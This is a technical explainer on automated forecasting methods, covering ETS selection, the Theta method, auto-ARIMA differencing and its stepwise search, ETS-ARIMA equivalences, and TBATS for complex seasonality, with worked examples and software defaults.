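Forecasters can use the AIC to choose between additive and multiplicative errors because it depends on the likelihood. Comparing point forecast errors would not separate the two, since both models give the same point forecasts when their parameters are the same.

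Hyndman and Khandakar apply the procedure to four real series.

| Series | Observations | Model chosen | Smoothing parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 10-year bond yield, monthly | 125 | ETS(A,Ad,N) | α = 1.00, β = 0.095, φ = 0.80 |
| US net electricity generation, yearly | 55 | ETS(M,A,N) | α = 1.00, β = 0.22 |
| UK car production, quarterly | 113 | ETS(A,N,A) | α = 0.62, γ = 0.0001 |
| Overseas visitors to Australia, monthly | 240 | ETS(M,A,M) | α = 0.61, β = 0.0002, γ = 0.19 |

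Here β, the share of each error that goes into the growth term, is the product of α and β′. For bond yields, the forecast starts from the last observation, like a naive forecast, and adds at most about four times the latest slope. The seasonal pattern of UK car production is practically fixed. For electricity, the slope changes by more than a fifth of each error, so uncertainty grows quickly. The 95 per cent interval runs from 3,702 to 4,098 billion kilowatt-hours one year ahead and from 3,012 to 5,730 ten years ahead.

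### Default settings

By default, `ets` in R's forecast package considers only 15 of the 30 models. It excludes 11 that divide by a state, such as the level or a seasonal factor, which may be close to zero. Nine of these combine additive errors with a multiplicative trend or season, and two combine multiplicative errors and trend with an additive season. R Documentation's *Exponential smoothing state space model*, the help page for `ets` in version 8.23.0 of the package, describes the excluded models as having infinite variance. Four of the remaining 19 have a multiplicative trend, and `ets` tries them only if the user asks. R-universe's *Package 'smooth'*, the manual for another R package, gives the same totals of 19 models with finite variance and 15 in the default search. For a series with no seasonal period, six candidates remain.

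The help page also shows that `ets` now selects by AICc instead of AIC. According to the change log on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, this switch came in version 5.0. *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models* (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026) documents version 9.0.2 from March 2026, and the change log records no later change to these defaults. Since version 9.0.0, `ets` has accepted missing values. Earlier versions kept only the longest unbroken stretch of data, so they could discard half of a series because of a single gap in the middle.

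Nixtla's *AutoETS Model*, the guide to the Python version in StatsForecast, covers the same 15 candidates. It lists no multiplicative trends and excludes ETS(A,N,M), ETS(A,A,M) and ETS(A,Ad,M). It also describes two sets of limits on the smoothing parameters. The traditional limits keep each recursion a weighted average. The "admissible" limits require only that the distant past stop affecting current forecasts, so they allow α up to 2 for ETS(A,N,N). R's default applies both sets together. Implementations with the same settings can still produce different forecasts, because the numerical search for the parameter estimates may stop at different points. Two ETS implementations disagreed in one 2026 comparison.

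### Assumptions and limits

Every ETS model is non-stationary, meaning that the series has no fixed mean to which it returns. A model with seasonality or an undamped trend needs two rounds of differencing to become stationary, and any other ETS model needs one. For a series that returns to a fixed mean, such as a machine's temperature under a thermostat, Hyndman and Khandakar recommend an ARIMA model. The linear ETS models are special cases of ARIMA, but the non-linear ones have no ARIMA equivalent.

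ETS also assumes that the level, growth and seasonal pattern drift gradually and at constant rates, so the same α applies in quiet years and in the month after a competitor closes. A single abrupt shift in the series tends to raise the estimate of α, which makes the forecasts react more strongly to ordinary noise.

Multiplicative errors are numerically unstable when data contain zeros or negative values, so `ets` and AutoETS choose from only the six fully additive models if a series is not strictly positive. A single month without sales rules out all the others, even if the seasonal swings grow with the level. However, the additive models can forecast negative sales. For example, a forecast with a level of 10 and a slope of −2 reaches zero in five steps and is negative after that.

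ETS also allows only one seasonal period per series, so it has the same difficulty with daily sales as seasonal naive. Long periods need many starting values. A monthly model with trend and season has 17 parameters: three smoothing weights, a starting level and slope, 11 free seasonal terms and the error variance. Daily data with a yearly cycle would need 364 free seasonal terms. *R/ets.R*, the source code of `ets` from 2024, therefore drops seasonality whenever the period exceeds 24. Hourly data with a daily cycle can still get a seasonal model, but weekly data with a yearly cycle get a non-seasonal forecast. The function issues a warning, which someone running thousands of series at once may miss.

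The AICc correction causes a less visible problem in short seasonal series. For the twelve quarters of the example, a model with trend and season has nine parameters and a correction of 90, the same as the model with a separate line for each quarter. Without the trend, it has seven parameters and a correction of 28. After adding the ordinary AIC penalties, the trend has to lower minus twice the log-likelihood by more than 66 for the model with trend to have the lower AICc. This requires reducing the sum of squared errors by a factor of over about 245.

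Rough calculations suggest that including the trend reduces this sum by a factor of about 8 with additive errors and season, and about 90 with multiplicative ones. `ets` would therefore probably drop the trend, even though it is visible in the table, and its forecast error would be near the 6.05 in the no-trend row. With a fourth year of data, the required factor falls from 245 to 3.5, which the trend easily achieves.

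For series with six observations or fewer, `ets` instead fits Holt's linear method and simple exponential smoothing, both without a seasonal component, and keeps the one with the smaller error variance. For a constant series, it forecasts that constant.

### The Theta method

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000 and which did well in the M3 forecasting competition, is close to exponential smoothing although its description looks quite different. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space*, set out the standard version. It first applies the same 90 per cent seasonality test as Naive2 and, if the series passes, divides out the seasonal pattern. It then fits a straight line, A + B × t, to the adjusted data and builds two new series, called theta lines, from the formula

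Z(t) = θ × y(t) + (1 − θ) × (A + B × t)

Setting θ = 0 gives the straight line itself, and setting θ = 2 doubles every deviation from it. If the line is at 120 and the observation is 130, the two theta lines are at 120 and 140, and their average is the observed 130. The method extends the first theta line, forecasts the second by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts with equal weights and restores the seasonal pattern.

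Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, considered the original description difficult to follow, with its several pages of algebra. They showed that the method's forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift. This holds because smoothing is linear. Smoothing the second theta line gives twice the smoothed data minus the smoothed straight line. Averaging this with the extended straight line gives the smoothed data plus half the gap between the extended and smoothed lines. That gap grows by B, the slope of the straight line, at each step, so the forecast rises by B / 2 per step.

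In a long series the full formula is

F(h) = l(T) + (B / 2) × (h − 1 + 1 / α)

The term 1 / α is there because a smoothed level lags behind a rising series. Because the method uses half of B, it also makes up only half of the lag.

The method always halves the slope as a precaution, which makes its forecasts less accurate when growth is steady. In the example, suppose the software removes the seasonal pattern and puts all the weight on the latest value. The level is again 139.2, the drift is about 1.15 units a quarter, and the forecasts for year 4 are 123.1, 146.1, 167.8 and 131.2. Their mean absolute error is 3.2, compared with 0.56 for the multiplicative model with the full trend.

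On the actual twelve quarters, Theta would do worse because its seasonality test, like Naive2's, doesn't detect the seasonality, so the method ignores it. Fiorucci and colleagues warn that the test works poorly on series whose autocorrelations die away slowly, such as trending series. According to Hyndman, in *R/theta.R*, the R version runs the test only when a series has more than two full cycles.

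Fiorucci and colleagues also let the software estimate θ instead of fixing it at 2. The drift is then (1 − 1 / θ) times the slope of the straight line. At θ = 1 the drift disappears and the method becomes simple exponential smoothing, while at θ = 5 the drift is 80 per cent of the slope. A further version re-estimates the line as each observation arrives, so that early data cannot permanently fix the trend.

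R's `thetaf` function fixes θ at 2. Its prediction intervals use the same variance formula as simple exponential smoothing and treat the drift as known, so they are too narrow at long horizons when the estimated slope is unreliable.

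## Automated ARIMA

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, usually after differencing, which replaces the series with its changes. ETS tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, whereas ARIMA uses the correlations between observations at different distances in time. Analysts traditionally chose the model by studying plots of these correlations, and Hyndman and Khandakar note that many people found this subjective and hard to apply. Auto-ARIMA instead chooses the model with statistical tests and an automatic search.

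### The parts of the model

The autoregressive part predicts a value from earlier values. With one such term, the model is

y(t) = c + φ × y(t−1) + e(t)

If c = 50 and φ = 0.5, the series fluctuates around a mean of 50 / (1 − 0.5) = 100. After an observation of 120, the next three forecasts are 110, 105 and 102.5, each half as far from the mean as the value before it. The order p is the number of earlier values in the equation.

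The moving-average part predicts a value from earlier errors. Despite the name, it does not average observations. With one term, the model is

y(t) = c + e(t) + θ × e(t−1)

If the mean is 100, θ = 0.5 and the last forecast was 10 units too low, the next forecast is 105 and every later one is 100. The order q is the number of earlier errors in the equation.

"Integrated" refers to differencing, and the order d is the number of times the software differences the series. Suppose d = 1, the changes follow an autoregression with φ = 0.5 and no constant, and the latest change was 4 units. The forecast changes are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the forecast levels off 4 units above the last observation.

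The orders p, d and q define an ARIMA(p,d,q) model. The simplest cases are already in the pool. Nau, in *Slides on ARIMA models*, lists ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant as the mean forecast, ARIMA(0,1,0) as the random walk behind the naive forecast, and ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant as the random walk with drift.

Seasonal ARIMA adds the same three parts at a distance of one full cycle, with orders P, D and Q. A seasonal difference is y(t) − y(t−m), the change from the same season one cycle earlier. The usual notation uses the backshift operator B, which moves a series back by one step, so B y(t) = y(t−1) and Bᵐ y(t) = y(t−m). The full ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m model is

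Φ(Bᵐ) φ(B) (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ (1 − B)ᵈ y(t) = c + Θ(Bᵐ) θ(B) e(t)

Here φ(B) = 1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ contains the autoregressive terms, and θ(B) = 1 + θ₁B + … contains the q moving-average terms. Φ and Θ do the same for the P and Q seasonal terms. As an example, ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,0,0)12 without a constant multiplies out to

y(t) = φ × y(t−1) + Φ × y(t−12) − φΦ × y(t−13) + e(t)

A monthly forecast therefore uses last month, the same month last year and the month before that. Two coefficients determine all three weights.

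### What the long-run forecast looks like

The orders p, q, P and Q mostly affect forecasts at shorter horizons. At long horizons, the shape of the forecast depends on the constant and the total number of differences, d + D (*Constants and ARIMA models in R*, Research tips).

| | d + D = 0 | d + D = 1 | d + D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constant | Goes to zero | Flat line, set by the last few observations | Straight line, set by the last few observations |
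| Constant | Goes to the mean of the data | Straight line, with the average past change as its slope | Quadratic curve |

Automatic software leaves out the constant when d + D is 2, because the constant would add a quadratic trend to the forecasts, which is dangerous to extrapolate. If the slope is 2 units per step and rises by 0.5 at each step, the forecast climbs by 63 units in 12 steps and by 198 in 24.

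With a seasonal difference, the forecast also adds the latest seasonal pattern to the line at every horizon. Without one (D = 0), only the seasonal terms Φ and Θ can produce a seasonal pattern, and it fades as the horizon grows. With one seasonal autoregressive term of 0.5, the seasonal swings in the forecast halve each year. The choice of D therefore strongly affects forecasts several years ahead.

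### Choosing the number of differences

AIC cannot choose d and D, because the software calculates the likelihood from the differenced data. The twelve quarters of the example series give eleven first differences or eight seasonal differences, and likelihoods calculated from different data cannot be compared.

R's `arima` function treats the values before the start of the series as unknown, with a very large variance. This gives every model a likelihood for the same data, so AIC can compare models with different orders of differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar object that choosing d and D this way tends to give too many differences, which harms forecasts and widens the prediction intervals. They acknowledge that Hendry took the contrary view.

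Unnecessary differencing can widen prediction intervals. For independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 around a fixed mean, forecasting the mean gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 9.8 at every horizon. The changes between successive values have a standard deviation of 7.1, so a random walk fitted to the same data gives an interval of plus or minus 13.9 one step ahead and 48 twelve steps ahead.

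Hyndman and Khandakar instead use unit-root tests to decide how many times to difference a series. A series has a unit root if shocks to it never fade, as in a random walk, and each difference removes one unit root. A statistical test rejects its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, only if the data strongly contradict it. In most unit-root tests, the null hypothesis is that there is a unit root, so weak evidence leads to differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar chose the KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, because its null hypothesis is that there is no unit root.

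The KPSS test subtracts the mean from the series and keeps a running total, S(t), of the deviations. In a stationary series the deviations soon cancel out, but in a random walk they stay on one side of the mean for long periods and the total grows large. The test statistic is

Σ S(t)² / (n² × s²)

where s² is an estimate of the variance that allows for autocorrelation. If the statistic exceeds 0.463, the test rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level. The software then differences the series and repeats the test until it gets a result that is not significant. The default maximum is two differences, according to R Documentation's *Number of differences required for a stationary series*. At the 5 per cent level, the test should wrongly difference about 500 of every 10,000 stationary series.

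Seasonal differencing comes first, and the KPSS tests then use the seasonally differenced data. Current software decides on D without a formal test. It splits the series into trend, season and remainder, and measures seasonal strength as

1 − variance of remainder / variance of (season + remainder)

The measure is close to 0 for a series without seasonality and close to 1 for a strongly seasonal one. The help page on RDocumentation gives 0.64 as the threshold for taking a seasonal difference. At that value, the seasonal pattern has about 1.8 times the variance of the remainder.

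### The stepwise search

Once d and D are fixed, the software can compare models by AICc. With the default limits there are 324 combinations of p, q, P and Q, or 648 models with and without a constant. Fitting all of them to thousands of series would be slow, so Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm searches step by step. It begins with four models:

- ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)m
- ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)m
- ARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0)m
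- ARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1)m

For a non-seasonal series, the models omit the second set of brackets. If d + D is at most 1, all four models include a constant, and the current software also fits ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)m without one. The model with the lowest AICc becomes the current model.

The algorithm then tries up to 17 neighbours of the current model. Eight change one of p, q, P or Q by one. Four change p and q together, four change P and Q together, and the last adds or removes the constant. When a neighbour has a lower AICc, it becomes the current model, and the search continues from there until no neighbour is better.

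According to *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, the algorithm compares all the neighbours and moves to the best one. In Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, the source code of `auto.arima` as of March 2026, the search instead moves as soon as it finds any improvement, and it tries changes to the seasonal orders first. The final model can therefore depend on the order in which the code tries the neighbours.

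Several limits keep the search short. By default, p and q cannot exceed 5, and P and Q cannot exceed 2. In addition, p and q cannot exceed a third of the series length, and P and Q cannot exceed a third of the number of full seasonal cycles. For seasonal data, p and q generally stay below the seasonal period m. The search stops with a warning after 94 models. For series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12, the software uses a faster approximation to the likelihood during the search, then refits the selected model without the approximation.

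These shortcuts can change the result. For the textbook's example series of electrical equipment orders in the euro area, the default search chooses ARIMA(3,1,0), but without the approximation it chooses ARIMA(3,1,1). The source code includes a recommendation to turn off both the approximation and the stepwise search when analysing a single series, if time allows.

The algorithm also rejects some models regardless of their score. It solves φ(B)Φ(Bᵐ) = 0 and θ(B)Θ(Bᵐ) = 0, treating B as an ordinary variable, and rejects the model if any root is below 1.01 in absolute value. With a single autoregressive term, the root is 1 / φ, so any φ above 0.990 is excluded. Such a model is almost a random walk, and its estimates may be numerically unstable. A moving-average root close to 1 is often a sign that the series was differenced one time too many. For example, differencing independent noise gives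 e(t) − e(t−1), which has θ = −1 and a root of exactly 1.

The software also rejects any model whose estimation fails, on the grounds that a model that is hard to fit probably doesn't suit the data. Hyndman and Khandakar argue that the search always returns a model, because one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms cannot fail the root test. But the software stops with an error if no model fits or if differencing leaves no data, so a pool needs a fallback forecast.

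### Changes since 2008

Today's algorithm differs in several ways from the one in the 2008 paper. The paper used the Canova–Hansen test to choose D, which starts by assuming a fixed seasonal pattern. An older help page on RDocumentation lists the OCSB test as the default. That test starts by assuming a seasonal unit root, so it has the bias that Hyndman and Khandakar wanted to avoid. The dates in the table come from the release notes of the forecast package.

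| | 2008 paper | Current `auto.arima` |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of D | Canova–Hansen test | Seasonal strength above 0.64 (since April 2018) |
| Two cycles of data or fewer | No special rule | D = 0 (since January 2022) |
| Score | AIC | AICc (since February 2012) |
| Starting models | 4 | 4, or 5 if a constant is allowed |
| Neighbours | Up to 13 | Up to 17 |
| Smallest root allowed | 1.001 | 1.01 |
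| Limit on models tried | None given | 94 |

The change in the rule for D probably matters most. Hyndman and Khandakar applied `auto.arima` to the same four series as `ets` and have since rerun the analysis with version 8.23.0 of the package. The visitor series is in logarithms.

| Series | Model in 2008 | Model in version 8.23.0 |
|---|---|---|
| US 10-year bond yield | ARIMA(0,1,1) | ARIMA(0,1,1) |
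| US net electricity generation | ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift | ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift |
| UK car production | ARIMA(3,1,1)(2,0,1)4 | ARIMA(1,0,1)(1,1,2)4 |
| Overseas visitors to Australia | ARIMA(1,1,1)(2,0,0)12 with drift | ARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,2)12 with drift |

Both seasonal series now get a seasonal difference instead of a first difference. The coefficients of the 2008 model for visitors imply that the seasonal swings shrink by about 3 per cent a year, while in the current model they continue unchanged.

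Settings differ between packages. The `ARIMA` function in fable limits the sum p + q + P + Q to 6, according to R Documentation's *Estimate an ARIMA model*. Auto-ARIMA in the Python toolkit aeon allows up to three differences but only two moving-average terms. A reported result for "auto-ARIMA" is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing the package and version.

### The example series

The example's twelve quarters are enough for `auto.arima` to consider a seasonal difference, which requires more than two full cycles. In the first section, a straight line through the data had a mean squared error of 223.3, and adding quarterly offsets reduced it to 0.66. Seasonal strength is therefore roughly 1 − 0.66 / 223.3 = 0.997, far above the 0.64 threshold, so `auto.arima` sets D = 1.

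The seasonal differences are 8, 10, 10, 8, 8, 9, 11 and 9, with a mean of 9.125. Their KPSS statistic is about 0.11, well below the 5% critical value of 0.463, so d = 0. A model with only a constant has an AICc of 29.9, compared with 60.9 for the same model without one. Adding another term to the model with the constant would lower the AICc only if it halved the sum of squared errors, and the differences have too little autocorrelation for this to happen (−0.03 at lag 1, for example).

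The result is ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)4 with drift, a seasonal random walk with a constant. It adds 9.125 to each quarter of year 3, giving the same forecasts as seasonal naive with drift (125.1, 148.1, 170.1 and 136.1) and a mean absolute error of 0.56. Its 95 per cent interval is about plus or minus 2.2 units, compared with 18 for plain seasonal naive. The example is easy by design, with nearly constant yearly growth and almost no noise.

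The result also shows an advantage of differencing in short series. The seasonal difference removes the seasonal pattern without estimating any parameters, so the ARIMA model needs only two, the constant and the error variance, whereas the ETS model with trend and season needs nine.

However, AICc can also fail on a series this short. The first starting model, ARIMA(2,0,2)(1,1,1)4 with drift, has eight parameters including the variance, and there are only eight seasonal differences. The denominator of the correction, n − k − 1, is then −1, so the correction lowers the AICc by 144 instead of raising it. *R/newarima2.R* has no check for this. The model will usually fail one of the rejection rules, since eight values are too few to estimate eight parameters reliably, but if it passes, `auto.arima` will select it by a wide margin. Anyone running `auto.arima` on thousands of series with only three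 or four cycles should check for unexpectedly high orders or lower the starting orders.

### Different orders, similar forecasts

Two automatic searches often choose different orders for the same data. R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) fitted ARIMA models to an hourly electricity series with both R packages and tested them on the next 24 hours. The AICc values in the table come from the individual model summaries, because the post's final comparison table lists several of them under the wrong models.

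| Model | Source | AICc | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,1,1)(1,0,1)24 | forecast, default search | 15,581.1 | 4.97 |
| ARIMA(2,1,1)(0,0,2)24 | fable, full search | 15,588.6 | 5.19 |
| ARIMA(0,1,4)(0,0,2)24 | fable, default search | 15,598.6 | 5.04 |
| ARIMA(0,1,3)(0,0,2)24 | Chosen by hand | 15,606.0 | 4.95 |

The model with the worst AICc had the smallest error, although one day is far too short a test to rank models this similar. The full search in fable also missed the model with the lowest AICc, even though that model was within the search limits. This is probably because fable, like `auto.arima`, approximates the likelihood of long series during the search.

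The forecasts are close because the two models are nearly the same when both are written as moving averages, and any autoregressive model can be rewritten as a long moving average. The first four weights on past errors are −0.51, −0.17, −0.10 and −0.05 for ARIMA(2,1,1), and −0.51, −0.20, −0.06 and −0.08 for ARIMA(0,1,4). The seasonal weights are also close, at 0.51 and 0.16 for the first model and 0.50 and 0.13 for the second. According to Brockwell and Davis's textbook, which the post cites, real data rarely have a true order. A changed order is therefore not a concern if d, D and the constant stay the same, but a change in any of these can completely alter the long-run forecast.

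### Assumptions and limits

*8.7 ARIMA modelling in R* describes a modelling procedure with seven steps. The algorithm covers only three of them: differencing, choosing candidate orders and comparing them by AICc. The forecaster still has to look for unusual observations, transform the data if necessary, check the residuals and decide whether the forecasts make sense. Forecasters skip most of these manual steps when they have thousands of series.

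ARIMA assumes that the errors have constant variance, so a series whose swings grow with its level needs a transformation, such as logarithms. In the example, a seasonal random walk with drift, fitted to the logarithms, forecasts 173.1 for the third-quarter peak, which is closer to the actual 172 than the 170.1 above. But it assumes constant percentage growth, which is slightly too fast for this series, and its mean absolute error is 0.83.

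A permanent jump in the level can look like a unit root. For example, if a series has 60 observations, a noise standard deviation of 5, and a mean that rises by 10 halfway through, the expected KPSS statistic is about 1.7, so the software will almost certainly difference the series. Differencing helps the point forecast, which then starts from the new level instead of returning to the overall mean. But the prediction intervals widen with the horizon as if such jumps could happen at any time.

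Like ETS, a seasonal ARIMA model has only one seasonal period.

### The overlap with ETS

The ARIMA and ETS families overlap, and each contains models that the other lacks. Forecasters often assume that ARIMA is more general and includes ETS as a special case, which OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS* calls a myth.

Simple exponential smoothing belongs to both. In its state space form, each observation is the previous level plus an error, and the level then moves by α times that error. Subtracting one observation from the next gives

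y(t) − y(t−1) = e(t) − (1 − α) × e(t−1)

Simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = α − 1, so a smoothing weight of α = 0.3 corresponds to θ = −0.7. The other fully additive ETS models also have ARIMA equivalents, and the table lists the main ones.

| ETS model | Equivalent ARIMA model |
|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N), simple exponential smoothing | ARIMA(0,1,1) |
| ETS(A,A,N), Holt's linear method | ARIMA(0,2,2) |
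| ETS(A,Ad,N), damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) |
| ETS(A,A,A), additive Holt-Winters | ARIMA(0,1,m+1)(0,1,0)m |

Some ETS and ARIMA models are equivalent, but the limits on an automated search may exclude one of the two forms. For US bond yields, `auto.arima` chose ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = 0.32. This corresponds to α = 1.32, so an error of 10 raises the forecast by 13.2. The default limits in `ets` keep α below 1, and `ets` chose a damped trend instead. The ARIMA equivalents of seasonal ETS models need at least m moving-average terms, but `auto.arima` normally keeps q below m. It can therefore only approximate these models, for example with ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)m.

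The ETS and ARIMA model classes overlap, but ETS also has non-linear models, which ARIMA lacks. These can describe swings that grow with the level of the series, with no need to transform the data. ARIMA has stationary models, which ETS lacks, and many more seasonal models, but it was not more accurate than ETS on the seasonal series of the M3 competition.

### Why AIC cannot choose between the families

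For US electricity generation, R reports an AIC of 634.0 for ETS(M,A,N) and 578.7 for ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift. Hyndman and Khandakar state that these two values are not comparable, so the 55-point difference does not show that ARIMA is better, though a difference that large between two ETS models would be overwhelming.

Most of the gap comes from how the software calculates the scores. The AIC for ETS leaves out the constant terms of the likelihood, which are the same for every ETS model of a series, whereas the AIC for ARIMA includes them. For n observations, the missing amount is n × (log(2π / n) + 1), or −64.3 for the 55 years of data. Adding it back reduces the ETS score to 569.7, 9 points better than ARIMA's.

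The corrected scores still cannot be used to choose between the ETS and ARIMA models, because the ETS likelihood covers 55 yearly values and depends on an estimated starting level and slope, whereas the ARIMA likelihood covers 54 yearly changes. For the same reason, AIC cannot be used to choose d.

The choice between the ETS and ARIMA models affects the prediction interval more than the point forecast. Ten years ahead, the point forecasts are fairly close, at 4,371 billion kilowatt-hours for ETS and 4,529 for ARIMA. The 95 per cent interval is much wider for ETS (3,012 to 5,730) than for ARIMA (4,172 to 4,887), because average yearly growth is fixed in the ARIMA model but can change in the ETS model.

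OTexts compares ARIMA and ETS models by their errors on data not used to fit them. On Australian cement production, the ARIMA model had an AIC of −109 and the ETS model −2.2, and ARIMA also fitted the 20 years of training data slightly better. Over the next 25 quarters, however, ETS had the lower root mean squared error, 0.184 against 0.200 for ARIMA. On yearly air passenger numbers, one-step forecasts from successive origins had a mean squared error of 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA. Two series cannot show which family is better in general, but this kind of comparison is valid even when the models have different likelihoods.

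## TBATS for several or fractional seasonal periods

TBATS is an exponential smoothing method for series that have several seasonal periods, or a period that is not a whole number. De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder (2011) introduced it in *Forecasting Time Series with Complex Seasonal Patterns Using Exponential Smoothing*. The letters stand for trigonometric seasonality, Box-Cox transformation, ARMA errors, trend and seasonal components. The same article describes BATS, which uses a separate seasonal term for each position in the cycle, as Holt-Winters does, instead of trigonometric terms.

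### Three difficult series

De Livera and colleagues test TBATS on three series, including weekly US petrol supply, whose yearly cycle lasts 365.25 / 7 = 52.18 weeks. BATS and ETS need a whole-number period, and rounding to 52 makes the model's year slightly too short. Over the 484 weeks used for fitting, the discrepancy adds up to 1.7 weeks, enough to misplace a holiday peak. The seasonal terms can adapt to this shift, but the model updates each one only once a year.

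Another series counts the calls to a North American bank in five-minute intervals, from 7:00 am to 9:05 pm on weekdays. A day has 169 intervals and a week has 845. The daily pattern fits inside the weekly one, so BATS needs 845 starting values for the two patterns, and twelve weeks of data contain only twelve observations per value. Call counts at 10:00 and 10:05 on a Monday should be similar, but BATS estimates a separate seasonal term for each time, so the noise in each estimate carries over into the forecasts.

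Daily electricity demand in Turkey has a weekly pattern and two yearly ones. Weather and national holidays follow the Gregorian year of 365.25 days, while religious holidays follow the Islamic year of 354.37 days and so fall about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year. A single yearly pattern would blur the two together. If the periods were rounded to whole days, a model with one seasonal term for each pattern would need 7 + 354 + 365 = 726 starting values.

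Seasonal ARIMA avoids starting values by differencing, but long periods cause other problems. According to OTexts' *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*, `auto.arima` accepts periods up to 350 but usually runs out of memory above about 200. For daily data with yearly seasonality, a seasonal difference compares each day with a single day a year earlier, and the model does not make the seasonal pattern smooth.

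### The equations

TBATS starts with a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each observation y(t) with

z(t) = (y(t)^ω − 1) / ω, or log y(t) if ω = 0

With ω = 1 the transformation only subtracts 1, and with ω = 0.5 it is close to a square root. It is meant to make the size of the swings independent of the level. In the example series, the gap between the first and third quarters grows with the level. On a log scale, the gap shrinks by 5 per cent from year 1 to year 4. With ω = 0.25 it is 1.11 in both years, so an additive seasonal pattern fits the transformed data.

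The level and trend follow equations close to those of the damped trend method:

- Observation: z(t) = l(t−1) + φ × b(t−1) + seasonal terms + d(t)
- Level: l(t) = l(t−1) + φ × b(t−1) + α × d(t)
- Growth: b(t) = (1 − φ) × b + φ × b(t−1) + β × d(t)

Here b without a time index is a fixed long-run slope. Damped growth returns to b in this model, whereas in ETS it shrinks to zero. With φ = 0.8, a long-run slope of 1 and a current slope of 4, the next slopes are 3.4, 2.9 and 2.5, approaching 1. The R function `tbats` prints no long-run slope among its parameters, which suggests that its damped trend flattens out, as in ETS.

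The error term d(t) may be autocorrelated in TBATS and follows an ARMA(p,q) model, which is an ARIMA model without differencing. If d(t) = 0.5 × d(t−1) + e(t), an error of 10 at the forecast origin adds 5 to the next forecast through this term, in addition to its effect on the level, growth and seasonal terms.

The seasonal part builds each pattern from waves called harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle per seasonal period, the second completes two, and so on. Harmonic j has two states, s(t) and s*(t), which it updates as follows:

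- s(t) = s(t−1) × cos λ + s*(t−1) × sin λ + γ₁ × d(t)
- s*(t) = −s(t−1) × sin λ + s*(t−1) × cos λ + γ₂ × d(t)

The angle λ is 2πj / m for harmonic j and seasonal period m, and the seasonal term is the sum of s(t) over all harmonics. Without errors, s and s* are the coordinates of a point that moves round a circle by the angle λ at each step. For quarterly data and j = 1, the angle is 90 degrees. Starting from s = 10 and s* = 0, the seasonal term runs through 10, 0, −10, 0 and back to 10. For the petrol series, which has a period of 52.18 weeks, the angle is 6.9 degrees a week. After 52 weeks the point is 1.2 degrees short of a full turn, so the model does not need to round the period to 52 weeks.

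In TBATS, each forecast error adjusts the height and timing of all the harmonics together, so the seasonal pattern can change over time. An unexpectedly busy five minutes at a bank also raises the forecasts for neighbouring intervals. In BATS, the same error changes the seasonal terms for that interval only.

Each harmonic needs two starting values, and a smooth seasonal pattern takes few harmonics, so TBATS can use fewer parameters than BATS. De Livera and colleagues needed 14 starting seasonal values for petrol with TBATS and 52 with BATS. For the bank calls, they needed 88 with TBATS and 845 with BATS. They also found a fast way to estimate these values. Once the smoothing and ARMA parameters are fixed, the errors are a linear function of the starting values, so ordinary regression can find the best ones and the slower numerical search only has to handle the remaining parameters.

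### Choosing the harmonics and the errors

The software must decide how many harmonics each seasonal period gets. De Livera and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Remove a rough trend and regress the data on sine and cosine waves, adding one harmonic at a time. An F-test, which compares the squared errors with and without the new waves, decides whether to keep it.
2. Fit TBATS with this first guess, then add harmonics to one seasonal period at a time for as long as the AIC falls.
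3. Run the auto-ARIMA search on the residuals, without differencing, to find p and q. Refit the model with these ARMA errors and keep them only if the AIC is lower.

Each extra harmonic adds 4 to the AIC penalty. The AIC also decides whether to use the Box-Cox transformation, a trend and damping.

The source code of R's `tbats`, by Slava Razbash and Rob Hyndman, simplifies model selection by omitting F-tests. For long seasonal periods, it fits models with five, six and seven harmonics, then moves in the direction of the lowest AIC until the AIC rises. It then tries six combinations of transformation and trend, each with and without ARMA errors if `auto.arima` finds any. A search that ends at eight harmonics can require fitting 17 seasonal models. The function also fits a non-seasonal model and returns it if its AIC is lower.

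Stopping at the first rise in AIC can miss a better model further on. For example, a ninth harmonic alone may not help model a pattern with a sharp holiday peak, even if adding the ninth to twelfth together would help a lot. The code also uses AIC throughout instead of AICc, so it is more likely than `ets` or `auto.arima` to choose large models on short series.

### Results on the three series

For petrol, De Livera and colleagues fitted the models to the first 484 weeks and forecast within the remaining 261. The selected TBATS model had seven harmonics and a lower error than BATS at every lead time. This is good evidence that a fractional period and a smooth pattern help on this series, but it is only one series. BATS with a period of 52 is also a weak benchmark, because it has the wrong cycle length and nearly four times as many starting values.

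For the bank calls, TBATS represents the daily and weekly patterns with 44 harmonics in total. For Turkish electricity, it separates demand into a trend, a weekly pattern and one yearly pattern for each calendar, not all of which are visible in a plot of the data. The two yearly patterns are hard to tell apart in a short series. The calendars drift apart by about 65 days in six years and take about 34 years to realign, so the model has to estimate both patterns from a fraction of that cycle.

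TBATS accuracy across large collections of series is a separate question, which forecasting competitions can answer better than three examples.

### Where TBATS breaks

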